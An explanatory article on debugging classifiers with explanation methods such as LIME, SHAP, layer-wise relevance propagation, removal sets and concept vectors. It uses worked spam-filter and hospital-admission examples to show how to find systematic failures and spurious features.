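# Debugging classifiers with explanations: finding systematic failures and comparing two models

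## What do explanations add to a classifier's error rate?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might classify an email as "spam" or "legitimate", or a chest X-ray as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Most classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. Debugging a classifier with explanations means working out why it gave particular answers, then using those reasons to find where it fails systematically or how it differs from another classifier for the same task.

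Developers usually judge a classifier on a test set of labelled examples held out from training. Accuracy is the share of these that the classifier labels correctly, and the error rate is the rest. A typical two-class classifier computes a score between 0 and 1 and compares it with a threshold. For a spam filter, a confusion matrix counts the four possible outcomes: spam flagged, spam missed, legitimate mail flagged and legitimate mail let through. These figures are good for ranking models, but, as *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations* (Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2017) points out, they do not show how or why a model fails.

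### Wrong on a group, or right for a bad reason

In an invented example, a company tests a spam filter on 1,000 messages, half of them spam. The filter catches 460 of the 500 spam messages and wrongly flags 20 of the 500 legitimate ones, so its accuracy is 94 percent. The table splits these counts by language. Its last row comes from a further experiment on the English spam.

| Messages | Flagged as spam | Let through | Errors |
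|---|---|---|---|
| English spam (460) | 452 | 8 | 8 (1.7%) |
| English legitimate (480) | 19 | 461 | 19 (4.0%) |
| Spanish spam (40) | 8 | 32 | 32 (80%) |
| Spanish legitimate (20) | 1 | 19 | 1 (5.0%) |
| All (1,000) | 480 | 520 | 60 (6.0%) |
| English spam with its footer deleted (460) | 92 | 368 | 368 (80%) |

Spanish spam is a failure region, also called an "error slice", which is a describable group of inputs on which a model errs much more often than elsewhere. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, write the condition as e(S with y and the attribute) ≫ e(S with y but without it), where e is the error rate, S a set of inputs and y their true class. Here y is "spam" and the attribute is "in Spanish". The error rate is 80 percent on Spanish spam and 1.7 percent on other spam. No fixed ratio defines "much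 more often", but in their chest X-ray experiments Liu and colleagues kept only classifiers with an accuracy gap of at least 10 percent between the groups.

They produced such gaps in three ways: by making medical devices such as tubes correlate with the absence of a collapsed lung in the training data, by making side-view images rare among the positive cases of an enlarged heart, and by flipping 30 percent of the positive labels in one group. The resulting regions can look alike in a table of errors, but a developer would have to fix each cause differently.

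Anyone with labels can find the Spanish failure region by splitting the spam test by language and counting the errors in each group. But often nobody thinks of the right split, or nobody recorded the attribute it requires. Researchers have therefore built slice discovery methods, which automatically search for failure regions that nobody has labelled in advance.

The last row of the table shows a different fault. Suppose the English spam came from an archive that adds a one-line footer to every message, and no other message in the test has this footer. When the developers delete the footer, the filter catches 92 English spam messages instead of 452, so most of its correct answers on English spam depended on the footer. The footer is a spurious feature, which means it occurs with the label in the collected data but not reliably when the filter is in use. A classifier that gives correct answers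 by relying on a spurious feature is using a Clever Hans strategy, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

If the test had contained only English mail, the filter would have scored 97 percent, and counting errors would not have revealed that it relied on the footer. Finding that the errors cluster in Spanish mail doesn't identify the cause either, because the filter misses 80 percent of spam without the footer in both languages. A developer who stopped at "fails on Spanish" would probably collect more Spanish spam. If that spam came from the same archive, the next accuracy figure would look fine without the problem being fixed.

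In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94.0 percent on the test set, but explanations of its predictions listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. On a new collection of web pages, 819 for each class, accuracy fell to 57.3 percent, not far above guessing. A version trained after people had removed many such features scored lower on the test set (88.6 percent) but higher on the web pages (69.0 percent), so choosing by test accuracy would have selected the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

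The test set could not reveal the problem because it shared the training data's quirks. Image classifiers have the same trouble. One wolf detector responded to snow, and a horse detector responded to a photographer's source tag. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied the horse detector in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* and conclude that a low test error cannot by itself separate valid strategies from invalid ones. Data from another source can separate them, if it is available. An explanation is easier to get, and it gives the developer something specific to delete and test.

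### How local explanations work

A local explanation describes why a model made a single prediction. Many local explanations are attributions, which give each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. For an image, the features are pixels or patches, and an attribution drawn over the image is called a heatmap.

The methods are easiest to compare on a single tiny model. Shrink the spam filter to two features: x₁ is 1 if the message contains the word "prize", and x₂ is 1 if it has the footer. Two intermediate units, or neurons, feed the output:

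A = max(0, 0.2x₁ + 0.4x₂)

B = max(0, −0.1x₁ + 0.4x₂)

f = A + B

A message with both features scores 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, so the filter flags it at a threshold of 0.5. A message with only the footer scores 0.8, one with only "prize" scores 0.2, and one with neither scores 0.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near one input. It makes many altered copies of the input by switching off words or greying out patches, runs the classifier on each, and fits a weighted linear formula g to the scores. The fit minimises

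Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here z is an altered copy, D is its distance from the original x, σ is the width of the neighbourhood, and Ω is a penalty that keeps the formula short. The toy message has only four copies, counting the original. If each deletion halves a copy's weight, the best fit is about 0.04 + 0.13x₁ + 0.73x₂, so the footer has the larger coefficient. The method can explain a prediction only in terms of the features its formula uses. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no list of present and absent patches can explain.

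The LIME formula gives the toy message 0.91 where the filter gives 0.90. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, remove that discrepancy. They start from an input with every feature absent, add the features one at a time, and average each feature's effect over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of the other features, d is the number of features, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. In the toy case, "prize" adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, for an average of 0.15. The footer adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, for an average of 0.75. The two averages sum to 0.9.

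Lundberg and Lee (2017) called their version SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that it is the only attribution of this additive form with three properties: the contributions add up to the output, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature never loses credit when its effect grows. They also found the weights π that make a LIME-style regression return Shapley values. The exact calculation needs up to 2ᵈ sets of features, so in practice programs sample them.

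The uniqueness proof does not specify what it means for a feature to be "absent". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with the model f = x₁x₂ and the input (1, 1). Each feature gets half the credit when the baseline is (0, 0), but the second feature gets all of it when the baseline is (1, 0). Both results are correct for their baselines, but a reader who sees only the numbers cannot tell which baseline was used.

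Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses the inside of the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, take the output score as a quantity called relevance and hand it back layer by layer until it reaches the input. The conservation rule requires the total to stay the same at every layer:

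f(x) = … = Σ R (layer l + 1) = Σ R (layer l) = … = Σ R (input).

The usual way to divide the relevance Rₖ of a neuron k is in proportion to what each lower neuron i contributed to it. With aᵢ for the output of neuron i and wᵢₖ for the weight of its connection to k, the share is

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ.

In the toy network, A receives relevance 0.6, which splits into 0.2 for "prize" and 0.4 for the footer. B receives 0.3, which splits into −0.1 for "prize" and 0.4 for the footer. The totals are 0.1 for "prize" and 0.8 for the footer.

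Bach and colleagues show that conservation alone does not determine how to divide the total. Dividing by size and ignoring signs also conserves the total, but it would give "prize" 0.26 and hide that the word counts against spam in neuron B.

Three reasonable methods give "prize" scores of 0.13, 0.15 and 0.10. The difference doesn't matter here, but it can be large on real models. Sarpong and Commey report a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A diagnosis that appears under only one method deserves suspicion.

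A minimal removal set is a set of features whose removal from the input changes the label, while removing any smaller part of the set does not. It assigns no weights to the features. David Martens and Foster Provost introduced the idea for documents in 2014. For the toy message, the only such set is {footer}, because deleting the footer lowers the score to 0.2, while deleting "prize" leaves a score of 0.8.

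Moeyersoms, d'Alessandro and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Classification Models Built on High-Dimensional Sparse Data*, give the example of a model that rates Anna as highly intelligent from the Facebook pages she likes. The rating changes only if three particular pages are all removed from her list. For a linear model, a smallest set can easily be found by ranking the features present by weight and deleting them from the top until the label changes. Other models need a search, which typically keeps deleting the feature whose removal lowers the score most. *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020) applies the definition to images, using segments of the picture in place of words.

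*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) uses small examples to show that removal sets and weights give different information about a decision. Suppose an input has two features. If either feature is enough for a positive decision, only deleting both changes it. If the decision requires both features, deleting either one changes it. The Shapley values of the decision are 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases.

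In another example with three features, the third has the largest Shapley value for the score (10, against 6 for each of the others) but no influence on the decision, because the score is already past the threshold whenever that feature could add to it. This is a good reason to prefer removal sets when looking for wrong labels, although they ignore evidence that changed the score without deciding the label.

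Concept-based explanation replaces pixels and words with properties that a person can name, such as "striped" or "water background". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collect examples of a concept and a set of random examples, and record the network's embedding of each, the list of numbers by which the network represents an input internally. A linear classifier separates the two sets, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary becomes the concept vector v. The sensitivity of a class to the concept, for one input, is

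S = ∇h · v,

the rate at which the class score h rises as the embedding moves along v.

In the toy filter, the embedding is (A, B) and the gradient ∇h is (1, 1). If the vector for "advertising language" were (0.8, −0.6), S would be 0.2, so more of the concept would raise the spam score. The TCAV score is the share of a class's inputs for which S is positive. Even a random set of images yields some vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, and discard concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5.

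### From single explanations to a diagnosis

People use these tools for failure analysis and differential analysis. In failure analysis, they look for the groups of inputs on which a single model errs, and for the reasons. In differential analysis, they compare two models for the same task, looking for inputs that the models label differently and for differences in the evidence the models use when their labels agree.

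A single explanation is not enough to find a systematic failure or compare two models. In the toy message, the footer decided the label, but that doesn't tell us whether it decides the label in five messages or in 452. The features behind a mistake may also produce correct answers on a hundred other inputs, and only a comparison with those inputs would show whether the features are to blame. Similarly, if two models use different evidence on one message, the difference may be typical or an exception.

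Kim and colleagues make the same complaint about heatmaps. If a cat's ears are highlighted more in one picture than in another, they argue, you can't tell from the two heatmaps how much ears matter for the class "cat". Reading all the heatmaps is rarely practical. The collection with the tagged horses contained 9,963 images, and Lapuschkin and colleagues describe expert inspection of single heatmaps as laborious and hard to scale.

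Analysts can aggregate many local explanations to describe a group of inputs or the whole model. They can read a few representative explanations, group similar ones and count the errors in each group, or add up all the explanations.

Moeyersoms and colleagues computed a removal set or Shapley values for each person in a model that predicted interest in a luxury retailer from several million web addresses, then summed the results over everyone. eBay ranked first by removal sets, with 7 percent of the total, but 17th by coefficient size, with 0.17 percent, because a coefficient doesn't reflect how many people visit a site. For almost any number of top-ranked sites, the sites ranked highest by summed explanations were enough on their own to reproduce the positive prediction for about twice as many people as the sites with the largest coefficients. The rankings from removal sets and Shapley values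 were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.97. But the sum mixes correct predictions with mistakes, so the ranking describes what the model uses and can't be used to locate its errors.

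## What can be learned by reading explanations one at a time?

The simplest way to debug with explanations is to read the explanations for a few predictions and look for something wrong. To test this with students, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies.

"Why Should I Trust You?" describes a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies on 20 images, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a simple linear model fitted to embeddings of the images from Google's pretrained Inception network. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

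Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning each saw ten of the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. The two mistakes were a husky on snow, labelled "wolf", and a wolf without snow, labelled "husky". The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. Then they saw the same ten images with LIME explanations, which mark the patches that counted most towards the label, and answered the questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a feature the classifier might be using.

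| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

At least 13 students named the snow only after seeing the explanations, which is too many to attribute to chance even in a group this small. But no comparison group saw the images twice without explanations, so some of the gain may come from a second look. The experiment also had no sound classifier, so the fall in trust doesn't show that explanations help people tell good models from bad ones. Students might have lost some trust in any model once they saw its patches.

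The flaw was also easy to find. It determined every prediction, the ten images included a counterexample of each kind, and almost half the students identified it without help. A flaw that affects one prediction in fifty would be much harder to find.

People probably learn more from a list of mistakes when it comes with explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study by Groce and colleagues in which subjects looked at many errors on the newsgroup posts without noticing the serious problems in the data.

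### Choosing which predictions to read

The researchers picked the ten images for the students, but a developer has to pick from thousands, and a random choice works only for common flaws. In the invented spam test, 460 of the 1,000 messages have the telltale footer, so ten random messages will almost certainly include some of them. Only 40 are Spanish spam, and ten random messages will include none of those about two-thirds of the time.

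Ribeiro and colleagues proposed an algorithm called submodular pick. It takes a budget B, the number of explanations a person is willing to read, and looks for B predictions whose explanations together show as many important features as possible.

The first step is to explain every prediction and put the results in an explanation matrix W. Each row is a prediction, each column is a feature, and the entry Wᵢⱼ is the size of feature j's weight in the explanation of prediction i, ignoring its sign. The importance of a feature is the square root of its column total:

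Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ).

The coverage of a set V of predictions is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations:

c(V) = Σⱼ Iⱼ · [Wᵢⱼ > 0 for some i in V],

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The algorithm starts with an empty set and keeps adding the prediction that raises coverage most, until it has B of them.

Here is an invented matrix for five messages from the spam test, with the weights multiplied by ten.

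| Message | footer | "prize" | "click" | "meeting" | "premio" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. English spam | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. English spam | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. English spam | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. English legitimate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5. Spanish spam, missed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Column total | 16 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Importance | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

On their own, the five messages have coverage 6, 8, 6, 2 and 1, so the algorithm picks message 2 first. Messages 1 and 3 now add nothing, because message 2 already covers their features. Message 4 adds 2 and message 5 adds 1. With a budget of two, the reader gets messages 2 and 4, for a total coverage of 10 out of 11.

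Finding the best set is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows a fast exact method. But the greedy set always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible coverage. This is because coverage is submodular, which means that a prediction never adds more coverage to a set than to a smaller set contained in it. For k picks, the exact bound is 1 − ((k − 1)/k)ᵏ, which is 75 percent for two picks and 67 percent for six.

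The guarantee applies only to coverage, though, so the algorithm can miss bugs. In the example, it leaves out the only message the filter got wrong, because it never uses the true labels and gives little importance to a feature with little total weight. A developer looking for failures could run it on the errors alone. Spanish spam accounts for 32 of the filter's 60 errors, so "premio" would then rank much higher.

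Crowd workers improved the newsgroup classifier more when submodular pick chose their examples than when the examples were random. Ribeiro and colleagues had the workers mark words in the classifier's explanations for deletion. Ten people each read ten explanations, the researchers retrained the classifier without the marked words, and new people continued from each result for two more rounds. The workers improved accuracy on the separate web pages in under 11 minutes of reading per classifier. They removed an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random examples.

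*Optimal Piecewise Local-Linear Approximations* (2018) reports a less favourable comparison, based on how far apart the selected examples lay. With four examples, submodular pick scored 0.63 for the spread of the explanations, and random choice scored 0.60. For the spread of the inputs, submodular pick did worse than random choice, scoring 3.20 against 3.75. Spread is not the same as usefulness to a reader, but the result suggests that submodular pick's advantage depends on the data.

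The algorithm is also slow because, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out, it needs a LIME explanation for every observation before it can choose any. In 2016, explaining one Inception prediction took about ten minutes, so 1,000 images would have taken about a week. Ribeiro and colleagues also left open how to apply the method to images, where a patch in one picture has no obvious counterpart in another.

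*ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) uses the same greedy procedure to cover inputs instead of features. Each local explanation is a small model that can make predictions, and an input is covered if at least one selected explanation reproduces the classifier's output to within a tolerance ε. On many of the problems tested, five explanations were enough to imitate the classifier faithfully. They give a reader a compact picture of the whole classifier, but they also reproduce its mistakes, which the reader still has to recognise.

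### How practitioners search for bugs

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, watched 18 machine learning practitioners debug an image classifier for an hour each. The practitioners had to take over an intern's model for ten bird species and decide whether it was fit for release. The researchers had planted faults by choosing the images carefully. For example, cacti appeared in every training photo of a gila woodpecker and in no others. The model also relied on water to recognise hooded mergansers, and on red to recognise pine grosbeaks, although the females are yellow.

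Participants could use any of the tools in any order:

| Step | What participants mostly used |
|---|---|
| Find errors | The confusion matrix, where a click on a cell opened its images |
| Form a hypothesis | Heatmaps of correct and incorrect images from two classes, side by side |
| Check the hypothesis | More heatmaps, or a list of how often the model used each named feature |
| Judge whether a feature is legitimate | A page of expert knowledge about each species |

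Some participants started with the list of features and then checked a few heatmaps, rather than the reverse. The list helped them quickly spot odd features that came up often, such as "cactus" and "water", while heatmaps were better for finding rare errors, such as a goldfinch that the model classified as a grosbeak because the lighting made it look red. A search box for particular features was useful for checking hypotheses, but only half the participants used it.

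Two-thirds of the participants searched successfully. They found 3.5 bugs on average, where a bug counted fully only if the person also proposed a sensible fix. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers raised four specific failures with each participant after a period of free exploration and omitted from their plots three experienced people who found fewer than two bugs. The study also had no group working without explanations, but in earlier interviews, most practitioners had skipped the checking step when they had few or no explanations.

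Participants examined the classes where the confusion matrix showed errors and often forgot that the model might use the wrong feature even for a class it predicted with high accuracy. Many noticed such Clever Hans strategies only by accident or after the researchers prompted them. Some wrongly assumed that any feature a heatmap marked was good if the image was classified correctly and bad if it was misclassified.

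Other participants settled on a hypothesis after very few images. One decided that the model had a general colour bias, found images of several species that seemed to fit, and stopped looking. Only two people asked how the heatmaps were computed, and nobody considered that the marked pixels might be partly noise.

Almost none of the participants could explain why the model had labelled a single lesser goldfinch as a hairy woodpecker. Only two, both experienced, offered a plausible reason, and the others said they needed more examples of the same failure to compare.

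More recent tools let people test a hypothesis immediately. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) presented eight machine learning researchers and engineers with two faults in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one, words written in a picture overrode what the picture showed. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted the model's job predictions towards lower-status jobs. The participants first saw only attributions for the model's internal components, each with a description such as "woman". They could then switch a component off or double its strength and run the prediction again.

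All eight participants moved from inspecting the model to testing hypotheses by changing it, and six based their trust mainly on how the model responded rather than on whether an explanation sounded plausible. Everyone got the attributions before the controls, so practice may explain part of the change. Participants also corrected some predictions without identifying the fault or the component responsible. They worried, reasonably, that a fix for one image might not work on others or might break something else.

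### Reading the errors of language models

Explanations of text classifiers built on language models can be read in the same way. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) trained three 2024 models to detect spam and phishing emails. The best, Gemma 2 9B, reached an F1 score of 0.91, where 1 means no missed spam and no false alarms. They then used SHAP to see which words contributed to its errors.

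Bobe and colleagues' main example is a computer security newsletter that is labelled as spam in the data but that the model classified as legitimate. The terms "Security" and "Industry News" pushed the score towards "legitimate" and outweighed "FREE" and "SPONSOR". They conclude from such cases that the model treats a formal, professional style as a sign of legitimacy. An analyst reached this diagnosis by reading representative examples from a cluster of failures, and Bobe and colleagues call the result a snapshot.

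The diagnosis is plausible but calls for caution. Bobe and colleagues attribute the rule to the formal style of Enron's emails, although they trained this model on two other collections too. The labels are also unreliable. When the researchers used the model to audit the data, its confident predictions contradicted 9,834 of 54,743 labels, or 18 percent. Some of these disagreements are presumably the model's mistakes, but a manual check found blatant scams labelled "legitimate". So some of the "errors" an analyst tries to explain in such data will be correct predictions.

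*Beyond Accuracy* (Dhara and Sheth, 2026) examines explanations one at a time for a toxic-comment detector built on RoBERTa, a 2019 model. The detector made 238 errors (118 false alarms and 120 misses) on 4,000 test comments. Dhara and Sheth use a few representative cases to describe recurring failures, such as false alarms set off by a single charged word and misses where the hostility was indirect.

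The two attribution methods gave different explanations. SHAP put most of the weight on a few words, while Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each word along a path from a neutral input to the real one, spread it over many. SHAP's explanations were just as concentrated when the model correctly flagged an insult, so a heatmap with one bright word isn't by itself a sign of a faulty decision.

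Language models that write free text have no short list of classes, but each step is still a classification: the model chooses the next token, a word or part of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, use this to explain failures on standard benchmarks. They find the first token at which an answer goes wrong and a better token that would have put it back on course. Then they explain the difference between the model's scores for the two,

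Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(better token),

using a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. A positive value for an input token means that it favoured the mistake.

In one case, the user asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls", where the better token was "and". In the heatmap, the word "commas" in the instruction had no weight against the mistake. In the larger Qwen3-4B, the same word counted clearly against it. Too little weight on relevant words was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

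However, most failures never reached this stage, because Tan and colleagues required a single better token that actually corrected the answer and a clear preference for the wrong token.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures collected | Clean enough to analyse |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Long tasks with tools | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
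| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% |

The input heatmap did not help explain 23 (40 percent) of the 57 clean failures from IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus. Tracing the weights through the network's layers explained some of these, but a substantial share of the mathematics failures remained unexplained. In one, the model wrote 0 instead of 1 after "1.4" in the decimal expansion of 1.0175²⁰, an error that no word in the prompt accounts for. If about a fifth of failures are clean and 60 percent of those have a readable heatmap, this kind of reading explains roughly one failure in eight. Some of the excluded failures may also be explainable, since Tan and colleagues think that their entry rule could be relaxed.

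Whether attribution explains a failure is partly a matter of opinion. Before they discussed their criteria, two annotators agreed on whether and how attribution explained a failure in 71 percent of IFEval cases, 50 percent of MATH cases and 47 percent of EvalPlus cases. After the discussion, they agreed on 88 percent of a set of EvalPlus cases.

An attribution can also identify words that affect the model's choice even when a person looking at the heatmap can't tell what went wrong. In a separate test on 60 failures, masking the highest-ranked input tokens (1.7 on average) always stopped the model from predicting its original wrong token.

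### How common is the flaw?

None of these case studies shows how often a flaw occurs. Analysts choose cases that are clear or typical of what they think is going on, and Dhara and Sheth deliberately avoided borderline predictions. The clean failures of Tan and colleagues all have a single identifiable turning point, so mistakes that build up over many steps are missing. Submodular pick doesn't give a fair sample either, since it avoids showing the same features twice and so hides how often they recur.

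A small random sample would give only a rough estimate of how common a flaw is. If 12 of 20 randomly chosen errors show the flaw, the 95 percent confidence interval for its share of all errors runs from about 39 to 78 percent. For the toxic-comment detector, reading all 238 errors would be practical. At a minute each, this would take about four hours and produce a count instead of a list of examples.

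Such a count would still depend on the reader's judgement of each heatmap, and it would not measure how often the same feature leads to correct answers. A direct test avoids both problems. For the phishing detector, one could rewrite a few hundred informal scams in a formal business style without changing their content, and count how many more of them the detector misses.

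## How do groups of identical explanations expose weak decisions?

If many predictions have exactly the same explanation, an analyst can count them instead of judging heatmaps one by one. The true labels then show the most common outcome in the group. In 2017, Krause and colleagues worked with data scientists and healthcare professionals to build a diagnostic workflow on this idea. Their model predicts whether a hospital will admit an emergency patient or send them home. Each input feature records whether a particular medication was ordered.

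The explanation for each patient is a minimal removal set: medications whose deletion from the record flips the predicted label, with none deleted unnecessarily.

### From one patient's record to a group

The procedure finds one removal set per patient and then compares the sets:

1. Delete each medication from the record in turn, run the model each time, and note the score.
2. Keep the deletion that moves the score furthest towards the other label.
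3. Repeat with the remaining medications until the label changes. If the medications run out first, the patient has no removal set.
4. Clean up by restoring the deleted medications one at a time. If the label stays flipped with a medication restored, leave it in the record.
5. Put all patients with exactly the same final set into one group.

In this invented example, a patient takes morphine and two antibiotics, vancomycin and piperacillin. The model predicts admission if the score is at least 0.5.

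| Deleted from the record | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 |
| Morphine | 0.65 |
| Vancomycin | 0.70 |
| Piperacillin | 0.72 |
| Morphine and vancomycin | 0.55 |
| Morphine and piperacillin | 0.58 |
| Vancomycin and piperacillin | 0.45 |
| All three | 0.30 |

The algorithm deletes morphine first, because that lowers the score most. It then deletes vancomycin, which brings the score to 0.55, and finally piperacillin, which flips the label. In the clean-up, restoring morphine gives 0.45, so the label stays flipped and the algorithm drops morphine from the set. Restoring either antibiotic as well would bring the prediction back to "admit", so the final set is {vancomycin, piperacillin}.

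The greedy search went wrong at first because either antibiotic alone gives the model nearly the same evidence of a serious infection as both together. As a result, neither looks important until both are deleted.

The search comes from *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, where Martens and Provost used it to find the words that made a classifier label a web page as adult content. If the model isn't linear, the search can miss a smaller set of different words, but this hardly mattered in their experiments. None of their sets needed the clean-up, and a further search that swapped words in and out shortened fewer than 1 percent of the explanations and took up to two hours for a single one.

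A more serious problem for grouping is that one decision can have several valid removal sets. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe a card payment that a bank's system flags because it was made abroad and at a casino. If deleting either fact would clear the payment, each fact is a complete explanation. A procedure that keeps one set per case puts the payment under "abroad" or "casino", depending on which deletion lowers the score more. Similarly, a patient in the vancomycin group might also have qualified for another group, so a group's size is a lower limit on the number of decisions its medications could explain.

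Many patients who received vancomycin may be outside the vancomycin group, either in other groups or in none, because deleting vancomycin alone would not have changed their label.

### Outcomes, explanations, patients

An analyst using the workflow of Krause and colleagues moves through three levels of detail. At the outcome level, the analyst sees how the patients divide into correct and incorrect decisions. Moving the threshold changes some predicted labels and therefore what it takes to flip them, so a group of identical explanations is specific to a model at one particular threshold.

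At the level of explanations, each line shows a removal set, the number of patients who share it, and what happened to them. Grouping patients this way makes a long list short enough to read. Of 2,201 patients, 729 fall into three groups, whose removal sets each contain a single medication: sodium chloride, ibuprofen or vancomycin. A clinician can judge these three lines, which cover about a third of the patients, in a minute.

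At the level of individual patients, the analyst opens a group and reads the full records. The patients in a group share the medications that decided their label, but any differences in the rest of their records may show why the same evidence led to a correct label for one patient and a wrong label for another. This is also the only level at which the analyst can notice that something is missing from the records altogether.

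There is some evidence that the middle level helps. In *A User Study on the Effect of Aggregating Explanations*, which they describe as work in progress, Krause, Perer and Bertini (2018) report that showing explanations in aggregate had a significant effect on people's ability to detect biases in data. Participants could compare subsets such as correct and incorrect predictions.

### Is the deciding medication a good reason?

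The hospital admitted 624 of the 2,201 patients, or 28 percent. If a medication is a good reason for predicting admission, the patients whose label depends on it should have a clearly higher admission rate than the others. Krause and colleagues measure this with an odds ratio, which compares the odds of admission inside a group with the odds outside it. The odds are the number admitted divided by the number sent home.

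For the sodium chloride group, the counts are:

| | Admitted | Sent home |
|---|---|---|
| Sodium chloride group (313) | a = 99 | b = 214 |
| All other patients (1,888) | c = 525 | d = 1,363 |

The odds are 99/214 = 0.46 inside the group and 525/1,363 = 0.39 outside it, so

OR = (a/b) / (c/d) = ad / bc = (99 × 1,363) / (214 × 525) ≈ 1.20.

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that the group is no more and no less likely to be admitted than everyone else. To see whether 1.20 is distinguishable from 1, one calculates a 95 percent confidence interval on the logarithmic scale, where the sampling error is roughly symmetrical:

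ln OR ± 1.96 · √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d).

Here ln OR is 0.183 and the square root is 0.132, so the interval runs from −0.075 to 0.442 on the logarithmic scale, or from 0.93 to 1.56 as an odds ratio. Since this includes 1, the data show no clear association between group membership and admission. There could still be one, since the data are also compatible with odds up to 56 percent higher.

The model's label for 313 patients depends on sodium chloride, which makes it a weak decision because those patients have nearly the same admission rate as everyone else. The rates are probably similar because salt solution is the standard fluid in a drip, and emergency departments give it to people with all sorts of complaints.

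The other two groups are very different. Vancomycin is an antibiotic for serious infections, and ibuprofen is a common painkiller.

| Removal set | Admitted | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Error rate if the model predicts "admit" for all | Error rate if it predicts "home" for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vancomycin | 136 of 185 | 8.7 (6.2 to 12.2) | 26% | 74% |
| Sodium chloride | 99 of 313 | 1.20 (0.93 to 1.56) | 68% | 32% |
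| Ibuprofen | 13 of 231 | 0.13 (0.08 to 0.23) | 94% | 6% |

The last two columns show why the odds ratio can't replace the error rate. The odds ratio depends only on the patients' true outcomes and whether they belong to the group, not on the model's predictions. For ibuprofen, an odds ratio of 0.13 would go with an error rate of 6 percent if the model sent these patients home and 94 percent if it admitted them, so an analyst also has to check the predicted labels.

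Even a strong association leaves room for many mistakes. If the model predicts admission for everyone in the vancomycin group, it uses a sensible clue but is still wrong about 49 of 185 patients, or 26 percent. That is hardly better than the 28 percent error rate it would have if it predicted "home" for all 2,201 patients. Conversely, an odds ratio near 1 guarantees a high error rate only if the whole group gets the same label. Deleting sodium chloride might flip the prediction from "admit" to "home" for some patients and from "home" to "admit" for others, and their other medications could make both predictions accurate.

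The odds ratio doesn't measure the drug's effect, because the infection leads to both the vancomycin and the admission. The association is good enough for prediction as long as doctors keep prescribing in the same way. If the hospital changed its antibiotic guidelines, the association could weaken even if the patients stayed the same.

An interval that excludes 1 is also weaker evidence when an analyst has checked hundreds of groups, because some intervals will exclude 1 by chance. The intervals for vancomycin and ibuprofen are too far from 1 for this to be a concern.

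### When the deciding information is missing

The team learned from some groups what information the model lacked. In one group, the deciding feature was an order for a contrast medium, a substance that makes blood vessels or organs show up on a scan. The order indicates that a doctor wanted a scan, but the model has no access to the result, which largely determines whether the patient stays in hospital. The model therefore can't use the order to distinguish a patient with a ruptured appendix from one with nothing wrong.

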